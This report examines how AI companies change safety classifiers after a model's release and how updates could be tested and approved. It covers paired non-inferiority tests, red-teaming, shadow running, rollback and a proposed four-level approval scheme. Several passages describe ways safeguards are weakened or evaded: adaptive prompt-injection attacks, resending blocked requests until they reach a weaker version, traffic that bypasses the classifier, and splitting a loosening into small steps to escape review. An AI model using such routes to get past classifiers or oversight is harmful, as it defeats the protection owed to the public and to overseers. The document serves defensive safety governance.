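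In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a review must evaluate both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The model's move triggers this review, and retraining a classifier for a model that is already public doesn't move the model to a new stage.

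### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's policy used to link safeguards directly to capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version specified which protections a model would need at each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't provide them in time. A weakened classifier could have been compared with those requirements. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

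The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It makes Risk Reports central, with sections on their timing, contents and external review. The first two reports came out in February and August. A periodic report can assess the safeguards in place when staff write it, but it can't check each update beforehand. Anthropic loosened Fable's cyber classifiers on 1 September, less than three weeks after the second report.

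In that case, the system card for Fable 5.1 provided evidence about the change because the new classifiers came with a new model. The August update to the biology classifier came without a new model or a named approver, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on the assessment of a whole model.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body decides whether the argument is adequate. After release, Google expects to update the safety case, and may update the safeguards, as testers attack the model and the company learns more about the threats. The framework treats safeguard updates as a way to keep protection adequate and doesn't address whether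 an update could reduce it.

All three companies explain how they approve a model in more detail than how they change its safeguards afterwards. They also disclose more about changes to their policies than about changes to their classifiers. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic (2026) announced two clarifications to its policy in April, even though both were minor.

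### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to deploy a model.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a numerical test for what counts as substantial, and each large developer explains in its framework how it decides. Because the law defines a frontier model by how much computation went into training it, a new classifier around an unchanged model would probably not require a new report.

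The duty to follow the published framework could matter more. A company that promised in its framework to test every new classifier would be legally bound to do so, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The relevant OpenAI document is the Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't include the formal change-management process set out in the company's Preparedness Framework. The governance framework's triggers for updating a Model Report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. Californian officials could still enforce its general commitment to keep risks within acceptable levels, but it contains no specific rule about retraining a classifier.

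### Testing by the US government

The federal government tests frontier models mainly through agreements with their developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested Fable 5's old and new classifiers, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, so CAISI could test an updated safeguard on a released model.

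However, much of this testing is meant to find out what the model is capable of, so developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. These tests don't measure how well the classifier on the public version works. Testing an update properly requires access to the model with the new classifier running, and preferably to the old classifier for comparison.

### How bank supervisors treat changed models

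Banks have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets credit and to estimate losses. In 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that such models are wrong. It called for banks to validate a model before using it and to validate any material changes. The validators needed some independence from the developers, and the expertise and authority to challenge them.

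SR 11-7 also recommended that when a bank adjusts a model, staff compare the forecasts of both the original and adjusted versions with what actually happened. If the adjusted version doesn't perform better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. Banks can make this comparison because they eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay.

In April 2026 US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that keeps validation and monitoring central but gives banks more freedom to match the effort to a model's importance. The new guidance excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it offers no ready-made rule for classifiers built on language models.

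The European Union has gone further with the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. A regulation adopted in 2014 divided changes to credit-risk models into those that needed the supervisor's permission, those that the bank had to report beforehand and those that it could report afterwards. A bank needed permission if, for example, a change reduced its total risk-weighted credit exposures by at least 1.5%, or those covered by the changed model by at least 15%. Risk-weighted exposures are the bank's loans and other credit, adjusted for risk, and a lower total lets the bank hold less capital.

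An increase of the same size didn't meet this test, since it would make the bank hold more capital. The test depended on the effect of the change, so altering a single number in the model could require permission. A supervisor can apply such a test because the bank can run both versions of the model on its existing loans. A similar limit on a safety classifier's miss rate would require the company and the supervisor to agree on a fair set of harmful requests for measuring it.

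## How can an updated classifier be shown to be no worse than the old one?

A company can run the old and new versions of a safety classifier on the same harmful requests, just as a bank can run two versions of a credit model on the same loans. This evidence is the easiest to gather, so a team would normally start with it. It can't show how the new version will hold up against attackers who adapt to it or how it will behave in live traffic. The team needs fresh red-teaming for the first and a gradual release for the second.

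### The paired test

The team collects harmful requests that neither version saw in training and runs both versions on each. It then counts only the requests on which the versions disagree: $b$ is the number that only the old version catches, called negative flips, and $c$ is the number that only the new version catches. The estimated increase in the miss rate is $(b-c)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of requests.

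The true rise may be larger, because the estimate depends partly on which requests happened to be in the set. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes only if the upper limit on the rise is below the margin $\delta$:

$$\frac{b-c}{n} + 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} < \delta$$

The factor 1.645 sets the one-sided error rate at 5%, so a version that is worse by exactly the margin would pass about one time in 20.

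Suppose that the margin is 2 percentage points and the team expects the versions to disagree on 3% of harmful requests. It also wants an 80% chance of passing a new version that is really just as good as the old one, which adds the factor 0.842. The number of requests it needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.03}{0.02^2} \approx 464$$

The two versions would disagree on about 14 of the 464 requests. The new version would pass if it missed eight that the old one caught and caught six that the old one missed, but it would fail if those numbers were nine and five. Because a single request can change the outcome, a team with so few disagreements should confirm the result with an exact calculation.

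Testing each version on its own separate sample would take far more data. At a miss rate of 5%, the team would need about 1,470 harmful requests per version:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

Pairing helps because one version can't get an easier set than the other. The benefit shrinks as the versions disagree more, and other assumptions matter just as much:

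| Margin | Disagreement | True change in the miss rate | Harmful requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3% | None | 464 |
| 2 points | 9.5% | None | about 1,470 |
| 1 point | 3% | None | about 1,860 |
| 2 points | 3% | 1 point worse | about 1,850 |
| 2 points | 3% | 1 point better | about 205 |

If two versions each missed 5% of requests independently, they would disagree on 9.5% of them, and testing both on the same requests would not reduce the number of requests needed per version. In the fourth row, the new version is 1 point worse, which is within the margin, so it should pass, but the team needs four times as much data to show it.

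The team has to choose the margin before it sees any results, as in a predetermined change control plan. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) bases the choice on the smallest difference that matters in practice or a tolerance someone has already stated. A paired comparison on 2,000 items is enough for a margin of about 1 percentage point if the two versions disagree on 3% of items. The paper's minimum of 2 points, for the same number of items and accuracy near 95%, is therefore too pessimistic for versions that rarely disagree.

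One mistake that can spoil the calculation is taking the set's harmful requests from the old version's own flags. In a paired test, every disagreement would then count against the new version, so a better classifier could fail.

The other mistake is to count near-copies as separate requests. Red-teamers often produce many rewordings of one idea, and a classifier tends to catch or miss them together. If a set contains 46 ideas with ten rewordings each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 460 requests provide only about as much information as 84 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a non-inferiority test for clustered data like this.

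### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Teams often compare the old and new classifiers, find no statistically significant harm and release the new one. This reverses the burden of proof, because a small or noisy test set makes harm harder to detect and therefore makes the release easier to justify.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a new model scores 20 points lower than the old one, although the company tolerates a loss of only 5. The test is small, with a standard error of 10 points. A rule that blocks a release only when the test shows statistically significant harm would release this model 56% of the time. A non-inferiority rule, which requires evidence that the loss is smaller than 5 points, would release it 0.08% of the time.

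They also simulated an update tested on 32 categories of data, with 512 examples in each. One category lost 2.2 points, just over the permitted 2. The common rule, which blocks an update only if it finds significant harm, released this one in 99.7% of trials, while the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. A loss so close to the limit is hard for any test to detect, so the common rule looks worse here than it would with larger losses. But it also became more lenient as the number of categories grew, releasing the update in 92.7% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32, because the usual correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence of harm in each category.

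### Separate results for each type of harm

An overall result can hide a serious drop in detection for one type of harm. Suppose that 50 of 500 test requests concern biological weapons. The new version misses eight of these that the old one caught, and catches eight requests elsewhere that the old one missed. Overall detection is the same, and the upper limit on the loss is about 1.3 points, so the new version passes if the allowed margin is 2 points, even though its detection of requests about biological weapons has fallen by 16 points.

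The remedy is to require the update to pass a separate test for each type of harm. Zhang and colleagues explain that the team can use the usual 5% error rate for each test, without correcting for multiple tests. An update that is unacceptable for even one type of harm can be released only if it passes the test for that type, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

Requiring an update to pass a separate test for each type of harm makes good updates fail more often. If a new version is as good as the old one on five types of harm and has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. To restore the overall chance to 80%, the team would need about 840 requests per type instead of 464, or about 4,200 in total.

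For rare harms, so many realistic requests may not exist. Zhang and colleagues ran into the same shortage with a small public collection of handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points, and their procedure kept the old model in every run, even where further training had improved average accuracy. No valid test could have done much better. With 36 images and not a single new error, the true loss could still be as high as 8 points. (The approximate formula above would wrongly put the limit at zero here, since it fails when there are no disagreements.)

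At a 2-point margin, a team needs at least 149 requests per type of harm, even if the new version catches everything the old one did. With fewer requests, the team can merge similar types of harm or accept a wider margin, but it should make that choice before testing and record what it gave up.

Harmless requests are much easier to find, so the matching test for false alarms is rarely short of data.

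### How repeated approvals can erode protection

A margin that is acceptable for one update can be dangerous if a company reuses it without comparing each update with the original version. Five updates that each lose the permitted 2 percentage points would lower detection from 95% to 85%, even though each passed a properly run test. On a service with 1,000 harmful requests a day, misses would triple from 50 to 150.

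If each updated classifier only has to be about as good as the last, small losses can add up over successive updates. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials that test whether a new drug is about as good as the previous one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several policies for approving updates to a binary classifier. An update had to improve sensitivity, specificity or both, and lose no more than 5 points of either. "Reset" compared each update with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compared it with the original. A stricter policy, BAC, compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window.

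In one scenario, the developer tried to provoke bio-creep. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end of each run, averaged over 50 simulated runs.

| Policy | Gradually worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
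|---|---|---|
| Keep the original version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset: compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline: compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC: compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first scenario, Reset approved about nine updates, and the classifier lost 7 points of sensitivity. Baseline prevented nearly all of that loss. But in the second scenario, after the classifier had improved well beyond the original, Baseline allowed it to lose most of that improvement. A company that keeps a fixed reference should therefore raise it after a proven improvement, or also compare each update with the best version so far.

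The stricter policy, BAC, was slower to accept real improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under BAC and 77.1% under Reset. That loss of 1.8 percentage points seems acceptable for a safety classifier.

Bio-creep doesn't always happen. In another simulation, the developer just retrained the same kind of model on a growing dataset, and every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity between 95% and 96%. The danger is greatest when pressure, for example to reduce false alarms, pushes updates in one direction.

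All of these policies assume that the data stay broadly the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier safeguards against bio-creep control errors only under that condition. Attackers change their methods, so this condition seldom holds for a safety classifier. A fixed reference still limits losses on old kinds of attack, but it gives no guarantee about new ones.

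To keep a reference, staff must preserve the old weights, threshold and software in working order so that they can run it on newly collected requests. If the classifier reads the guarded model's internal activations, they must also preserve the old guarded model. If they save only the reference's past decisions, they can compare later versions with it only on old test items.

A company that tests many updates will eventually approve a bad one by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable update, the chance of at least one wrong approval among 14 such updates is about even. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, divides a single error allowance among all future updates, giving each later test a smaller share. The allowance never runs out, and the amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of updates.

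### Reusing a test set

Good test sets of harmful requests are hard to build, so teams are tempted to reuse them for every update. If engineers learn from one result that a version failed on a particular group of requests, they will probably fix those failures, and the next score on the same set will improve more than real protection does.

Testing many candidates on one set causes the same problem within a single update. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When any candidate could go live by passing an ordinary 5% test, the procedure released a bad one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. Developers can also choose one candidate using separate development data and test only that one.

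In experiments on real data, Sunaryono (2026, *BRIDGE*) chose updates to prediction models and judged them on the same data. Across 11 datasets, 19.1% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on held-out data. This fell to 1.1% under a stricter procedure, which used two thirds of the data to choose each update and the remaining third to judge it, and required the lower limit of the gain to exceed a margin. Across all the collections of data, 38% to 64% of apparent gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of those above 2 points. Most of the models were small and built for tabular data, so these percentages may not apply to classifiers built on language models.

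Machine-learning competitions face a similar difficulty, because entrants can submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the published score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the entrant just sees the previous best again and learns little from small, random changes in the score. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error in the published best score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

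$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

In the usual system, which publishes every score, the error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 could multiply it by ten. The same increase would raise the Ladder's error limit by only about 12% on a test set of 10,000 items.

The Ladder is better suited to a competition for the best score than to a test of whether an update is acceptable. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), by Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, studies a stricter arrangement in which the developer learns only whether each update was approved. Across five updates, 31 possible histories of approvals and rejections could lead to a test, so a simple correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 31.

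In the earlier example, this correction would raise the required number of harmful requests from 464 to about 1,080. Five fresh sets of 464 would take 2,320 requests and still wouldn't hold the combined risk of a wrong approval to 5%. Reusing one set can therefore save requests if the developers learn almost nothing from each test. The same study develops corrections that need less data because they use the similarity between successive versions.

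Engineers need to see individual failures to fix them. A company can give them an open set for development and have a separate team hold a sealed set for release decisions. Once the engineers have seen a request from the sealed set, it belongs in the open set. The sealed set also needs new requests regularly, because attacks go out of date even if nobody leaks them.

### Why a new version needs fresh red-teaming

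A classifier that does well on past attacks may still be easy to defeat with a new attack. A fixed test set can't reproduce the way a real attacker can send a request, see whether it gets through and try again.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, with attacks that adapt to each defence. With one small open model, averaged across the defences, the most effective fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the most effective adaptive attack 41.8%. With another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, so a ranking based on fixed tests can be misleading.

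These defences protect agents against hidden instructions. The gap may be smaller or larger for safety classifiers, but the reason for it applies to both. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests, also treats a system's ordinary safety and its robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

A team can start by replaying every known attack on both versions. This takes little effort and shows whether any attack the old version blocked now succeeds. Red-teamers then attack the new version with the time and feedback a real attacker would have. When they find an attack that works, staff should try it on the old version too. If it works on both, the weakness isn't new, though it may still need fixing. If it works only on the new version, the update probably introduced the weakness.

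To compare the versions fairly, the team should also attack the old one again, with the same budget. Otherwise the old version may look stronger only because nobody has tried the latest methods on it. Testers also learn from attacking the first version, which leaves them better prepared for the second. To balance this effect, half of them can start with the old version and half with the new one. Automated attackers, like the one Anthropic ran on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, avoid this problem.

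Red-teaming seldom gives enough data to show that an updated classifier is no worse within a narrow margin. Suppose an automated attacker tries 100 harmful tasks and succeeds on four against the old version and seven against the new. If two tasks succeeded only against the old version and five only against the new, the upper limit on the increase in the attacker's success rate is about 7 percentage points. This result is too weak to establish whether the update did harm.

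More attempts would narrow the range, but the people and programs a company uses for testing still wouldn't be a random sample of those who will attack its product. A result such as "three teams found nothing in 40 hours each" shows roughly how much effort an attack takes. That can be more useful than a success rate, but it can't support a claim as precise as the paired test does.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes significant changes after release and the discovery of new ways around safeguards among its reasons to re-test a system. The second matters because a classifier can become easier to defeat even if nobody changes it, so an old red-team result becomes less useful over time.

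### Shadow running

A new version that passes these tests can still behave unexpectedly on real traffic. In shadow running, it scores live requests alongside the old version, but only the old version's decisions take effect. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes shadow running as the usual first step in deployment.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on updates to the software components of robots and similar agents. In an average run, shadow running found 17 cases of drift from the system's policies that isolated tests had missed. It also found eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault that appeared only under live timing. The components weren't safety classifiers, but a classifier can have similar trouble with timing, long files or unusual formats.

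Shadow running also shows which decisions an update would change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) suggests that developers declare before training which requests the update should affect. The developers publish a digital fingerprint of this declaration so that nobody can change it later without being noticed. Staff then run both versions on traffic and count the changed decisions on requests outside the declaration. This takes no labels, because staff don't need to know which decisions were right.

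A check for unintended changes would often raise concerns. Usama and Qadir updated language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. When they retrained models for one subject or one new rule, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the intended area. For the medical and legal updates of their two main models, accuracy outside that area moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. Training the new version to copy the old one's decisions on unlabelled prompts brought unintended changes below 5% for several kinds of update. A few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled samples were enough to confirm this.

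A 5% limit on disagreement is far too loose to protect against new misses. The invented service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the new version could miss every harmful request the old one caught and still stay well within the limit. To guarantee from the disagreement rate alone that the miss rate had risen by no more than 2 percentage points, staff would need the versions to disagree on at most 20 requests a day, or 0.0002% of traffic.

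Staff therefore have to examine the individual requests on which the two versions disagree. Balachandran proves that only these carry information about which version makes fewer errors, so labelling the rest is wasteful. In his experiments on text, document and image classifiers, labelling only disagreements cut the median number of labels needed to reach a verdict from 2,906 to 327.

This saves less labeling for a safety classifier because harmful requests are so rare. At the old threshold, the retrained model would allow at least 70,000 requests a day that the old model blocked. If about 40 of these were harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about one of them on average. A stronger model can pick out suspicious requests for people to check first. Balachandran's method allows this as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected and nobody uses the true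 answer to decide what to label. Mistakes by the stronger model then don't bias the result, although a poor model wastes labels.

Even if people label everything perfectly, shadow running doesn't test the new version against attackers who have adapted to it, because attackers see only the old version's decisions.

### Staged release

In a staged release, also called a canary release, the new version handles a small share of the traffic at first, and the company increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a serious fault. CrowdStrike's detection rules would have crashed far fewer computers if the company had first sent them to 1% of its customers.

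A small stage detects common problems more easily than rare ones. On the same invented service, a 1% release for one day covers 100,000 requests, of which only about ten are harmful. A crash would show up almost immediately. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add about 100 false alarms to the expected 1,000, about three times the normal random variation.

Staff would not notice a rise in the miss rate. With ten harmful requests a day, a rise from 5% to 9% would increase the expected number of misses from 0.5 to 0.9 a day. The old version would miss none on 60% of days and the new version on 39%, so a day without misses is weak evidence that the rate has not risen. Even if staff could identify every harmful request and ran both versions on each, collecting the 464 needed for the paired test would take more than six weeks.

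An uneventful first day after release shows that the software works and that users aren't complaining, but it doesn't show that the classifier still catches what it should. That evidence has to come from the paired test and the red-teaming done before release.

Two precautions make a staged release safer. The company should assign each account to one version, because otherwise an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached the weaker one. Someone with many accounts could still do this, but with more effort. The old version can also keep running in shadow on the new version's traffic, so that staff can quickly review any request that only the old version would have blocked.

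The evidence for staged release comes mostly from ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on applying it to retrained models when the data are changing. If a wave of attacks began on the day of the release, comparing the new version's results with last week's would make the new version seem responsible for the change. Running both versions over the same period avoids this error.

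### Rollback

If the new version performs badly, the company needs to return to the old one quickly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a system that does this for guardrails on language models. Staff can't alter a version once it is deployed, and several versions can run side by side. A central program directs each customer's requests to one of them, so the company can go back by redirecting requests to the old version. This design keeps a new release from damaging the old version, but it doesn't show that the new version performs well.

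Restoring the old weights alone may not be enough to undo an update. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on how engineers build and release AI software, recommends rolling back the whole configuration together. For a safety classifier, this would include the threshold, any policy text the model reads while scoring, and the software that prepares its input. If staff restored a model designed for a threshold of 0.5 but left the new threshold of 0.3 in place, they would create a third version that nobody had tested.

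Staff should test the rollback before they need it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places full deployment of safety-critical systems after shadow running, a limited release, and tests of both rollback and monitoring. Staff also need to decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, such as a given false-alarm rate or one confirmed severe miss. If they wait until the new version is live, anyone who wants to keep the update can argue that the latest figures are not bad enough to justify a rollback.

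Rolling back also reopens any hole the update had closed. If attackers already know about the hole, the company can block whatever either version flags until staff prepare a better version, though this causes more false alarms.

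## Which classifier updates should need prior approval, and what should be re-tested?

If a company carried out paired tests, fresh red-teaming and a shadow run for every update, it would update rarely and its classifier would fall behind new attacks. But skipping them whenever an update looked minor would sooner or later lead it to release a bad one. Researchers have proposed ways to work out which evidence a change invalidates and how much to re-test, but they say less about who should approve the change.

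### Finding the evidence that has lapsed

Most of these proposals start from a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. An update usually undermines only some of the evidence in that argument.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) present a safety case for a factory vehicle that uses a camera and machine learning to brake for obstacles. The safety case is a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. They turn each of these into a measurable quantity or a logical formula, and tag it with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive". When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the software highlights any evidence that no longer holds.

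The main example is a false alarm, in which the vehicle brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The safety case treats this as a loss of performance and not a danger, assuming that whatever is following keeps enough distance to stop. If the factory later put faster vehicles on the same route, a search for "braking distance" would bring up that assumption.

If the search shows that all the evidence still holds, the engineer only updates the recorded parameters. If some evidence has lapsed, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. If the argument itself no longer fits, people have to rework it. Cheng and colleagues built only a research prototype. They warn that the argument may have gaps, so a team may want to repeat some tests even when all the evidence seems intact.

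*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which is about engineering work done with AI agents, labels each piece of evidence unchanged, revalidation required, stale or unknown. A team may reuse evidence only if everything the evidence depends on is unchanged and the list of dependencies is complete. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, ties each piece of evidence to an exact configuration and gives it an expiry date. Expiry dates suit safety classifiers because attacks improve even when the classifier stays the same. Srivastava demonstrates the method only on an invented refund system and acknowledges that nobody has validated it.

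### How much to re-test

In their safety-case templates for autonomous vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) expect retrained systems to undergo regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. They also recommend releasing the change to a few vehicles first, because the full effect of changing a machine-learning component is hard to determine. If changes come too often to assess one by one, they suggest continuous monitoring and agreeing in advance how far each parameter may change.

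*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests check for weakened refusals, among other faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes scoring each category of risk separately and triggering a review if any score falls below its category's minimum.

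The amount of testing should also depend on the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, followed by a few targeted tests if the change is minor or a re-evaluation of the whole system if it is major. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), the extent of re-testing should depend on the stakes, the opacity of the change and how broad a claim the evidence has to support. Of the two most common classifier updates, moving a threshold is transparent because every score stays the same, while retraining is opaque.

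*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends listing in advance the events that would reopen a safety case, such as model updates, wider deployment and new intelligence about threats.

### Three tests and four levels

The scheme below sorts updates by three criteria. It is this report's own inference from its sources. No regulator or company has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

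The first question is whether the update can increase misses. Misses here include harmful requests that never reach the classifier and those that the system reroutes to a model capable of giving dangerous help.

The second consideration is whether staff can use stored scores to predict roughly what an update will do before anyone is exposed to it.

The third is how severe the harm is. "Severe" means harm on the scale of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and "limited" means something like help with gambling. Staff should judge severity as if the classifier did not exist, because otherwise a good classifier would make the hazard it guards against look minor and so justify laxer review. Srivastava has the same rule for high-consequence systems.

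The four levels are:

1. Staff log the change and need no approval.
2. Staff release the change under a plan that an independent reviewer has already approved.
3. An independent reviewer approves the individual change.
4. Outsiders test the change, or the company writes a new safety case.

An update that can't increase misses belongs at Level 1 if its false alarms are predictable and within a set limit, and otherwise at Level 2. An update that can increase misses belongs at Level 2 if the harm is limited or if its effect, measured on stored scores, stays within an approved range. If the harm is severe and the effect is unpredictable, it belongs at Level 3. Narrowing the policy text or putting a more capable model behind the classifier moves an update up one level, because either change alters the classifier's task.

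| Change | Can misses rise? | Do stored scores predict the effect? | Level, limited harm | Level, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier copied to another server | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Lower threshold | No, with one exception | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Extra classifier that can only add blocks | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Surrounding software | Yes | Yes, by replaying requests | 2 | 2 |
| Higher threshold | Yes | Mostly | 2 | 2 within an approved range, otherwise 3 |
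| New weights or training data | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker action when the classifier fires | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| Exemption for some users or products | Yes | Partly | 2 | 3 |
| Narrower policy text | Yes | No | 3 | 4 |
| More capable guarded model | Yes | No | 3 | 4 |

Software changes need a fairly low level of approval because staff can check them directly. If the weights are the same, replaying the same requests through the changed software should reproduce every stored score, and any difference is a fault. Staff also need to send a known harmful request through every route to the model, because a replay can't reveal traffic that bypasses the classifier.

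Stored scores only partly predict the effect of exempting users from a classifier. They show how many flagged requests those users made last month, but not what they will ask once the classifier no longer blocks them. Under this scheme, Anthropic would have needed independent approval to exempt its contractors from the biology classifiers.

An update that combines several changes takes the highest level that any of them requires. Staff should compare each update with both the current version and the last version that went through Level 3 or 4. Otherwise, a team could split a large loosening of the classifier into small steps that each stay at Level 2.

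| Level | Re-tests | Approver | Roll back if | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logged | Count of affected requests; known harmful requests sent through every route | Nobody beforehand | False alarms exceed the limit, or a known harmful request gets through | Old and new settings, time, person responsible |
| 2. Pre-approved plan | The plan's tests: for retraining, a paired test for each type of harm and a replay of known attacks | Independent reviewer, once, for the plan; software checks each release | A result breaks one of the plan's limits | Plan version, both error rates, negative flips, failed candidates |
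| 3. Independent approval | Level 2 tests, fresh red-teaming of both versions, shadow run | Someone outside the proposing team who isn't judged on user complaints | A limit set before release is broken, or staff confirm one severe new miss | Impact analysis, all results, reasons for the decision |
| 4. Outside testing or new safety case | Level 3 tests on the complete system, with outside attackers; tests of the guarded model's abilities | Senior safety executive, after reading the outsiders' report; a regulator where the law provides for one | An assumption in the safety case fails; if the old classifier can't protect the model, restrict access instead | Revised safety case, outsiders' findings, public summary |

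The most debatable entry is the approver at Level 3. An employee of the same company is never fully independent, and a determined chief executive could overrule them. But an outside body that had to approve every retraining would need staff, access and legal authority that no such body has today. An internal reviewer's written record at least gives a later inspector something to examine.

### Lowering a threshold

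Suppose the invented service with 10 million requests a day lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.45. At 0.5, the old model raises about 100,000 false alarms a day and misses 50 harmful requests. Stored scores show that about 8,000 requests a day fall between the two thresholds. The new threshold will block these too, and at most 50 of them can be harmful.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 can't increase misses, because everything that scores above 0.5 also scores above 0.45. If the company has set the limit for logged changes at a 10% increase in false alarms, the update stays at Level 1. An engineer makes the change, records it and checks the next day's count. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might add 60,000 false alarms, which would exceed the limit and move the update to Level 2.

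The exception concerns classifiers that flag conversations for people to read. Suppose a classifier flags 450 conversations a day, 20 of them harmful, and reviewers have time to read 500. A lower threshold flags 900, 24 of them harmful. If reviewers pick 500 at random, they will find only about 13 of the harmful ones, down from 20, so the stricter threshold has made the barrier worse. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first solves the problem, because the original 450 still get read. Staff should confirm that the queue works this way before treating the change as Level 1.

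### Retraining to cut false alarms

The same service now retrains its classifier to reduce false alarms and leaves the policy text unchanged. The retrained classifier may miss more violations, and scores stored from the old one can't predict its decisions. The update can go out under a pre-approved plan if the classifier guards against gambling, but it needs independent approval if the classifier guards against biological weapons.

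At the unchanged threshold, the new model misses too many harmful requests to pass the paired test. The team therefore lowers the threshold to restore the old miss rate. It then repeats the test on new requests, checking each type of harm separately, and has red-teamers attack both versions.

The reviewer should see the negative flips themselves as well as their number, because ten newly missed requests that use the same trick are more worrying than ten on unrelated subjects. The reviewer also sets the rollback conditions before release, which in this case might be a false-alarm rate above the old 1% or one confirmed request about weapons that the old version would have blocked.

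Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier would have been a Level 4 change, because staff narrowed the policy text before retraining. Level 4 would have required attacks on the new classifier by outsiders, and miss rates for both the old and new classifiers under each version of the policy text.

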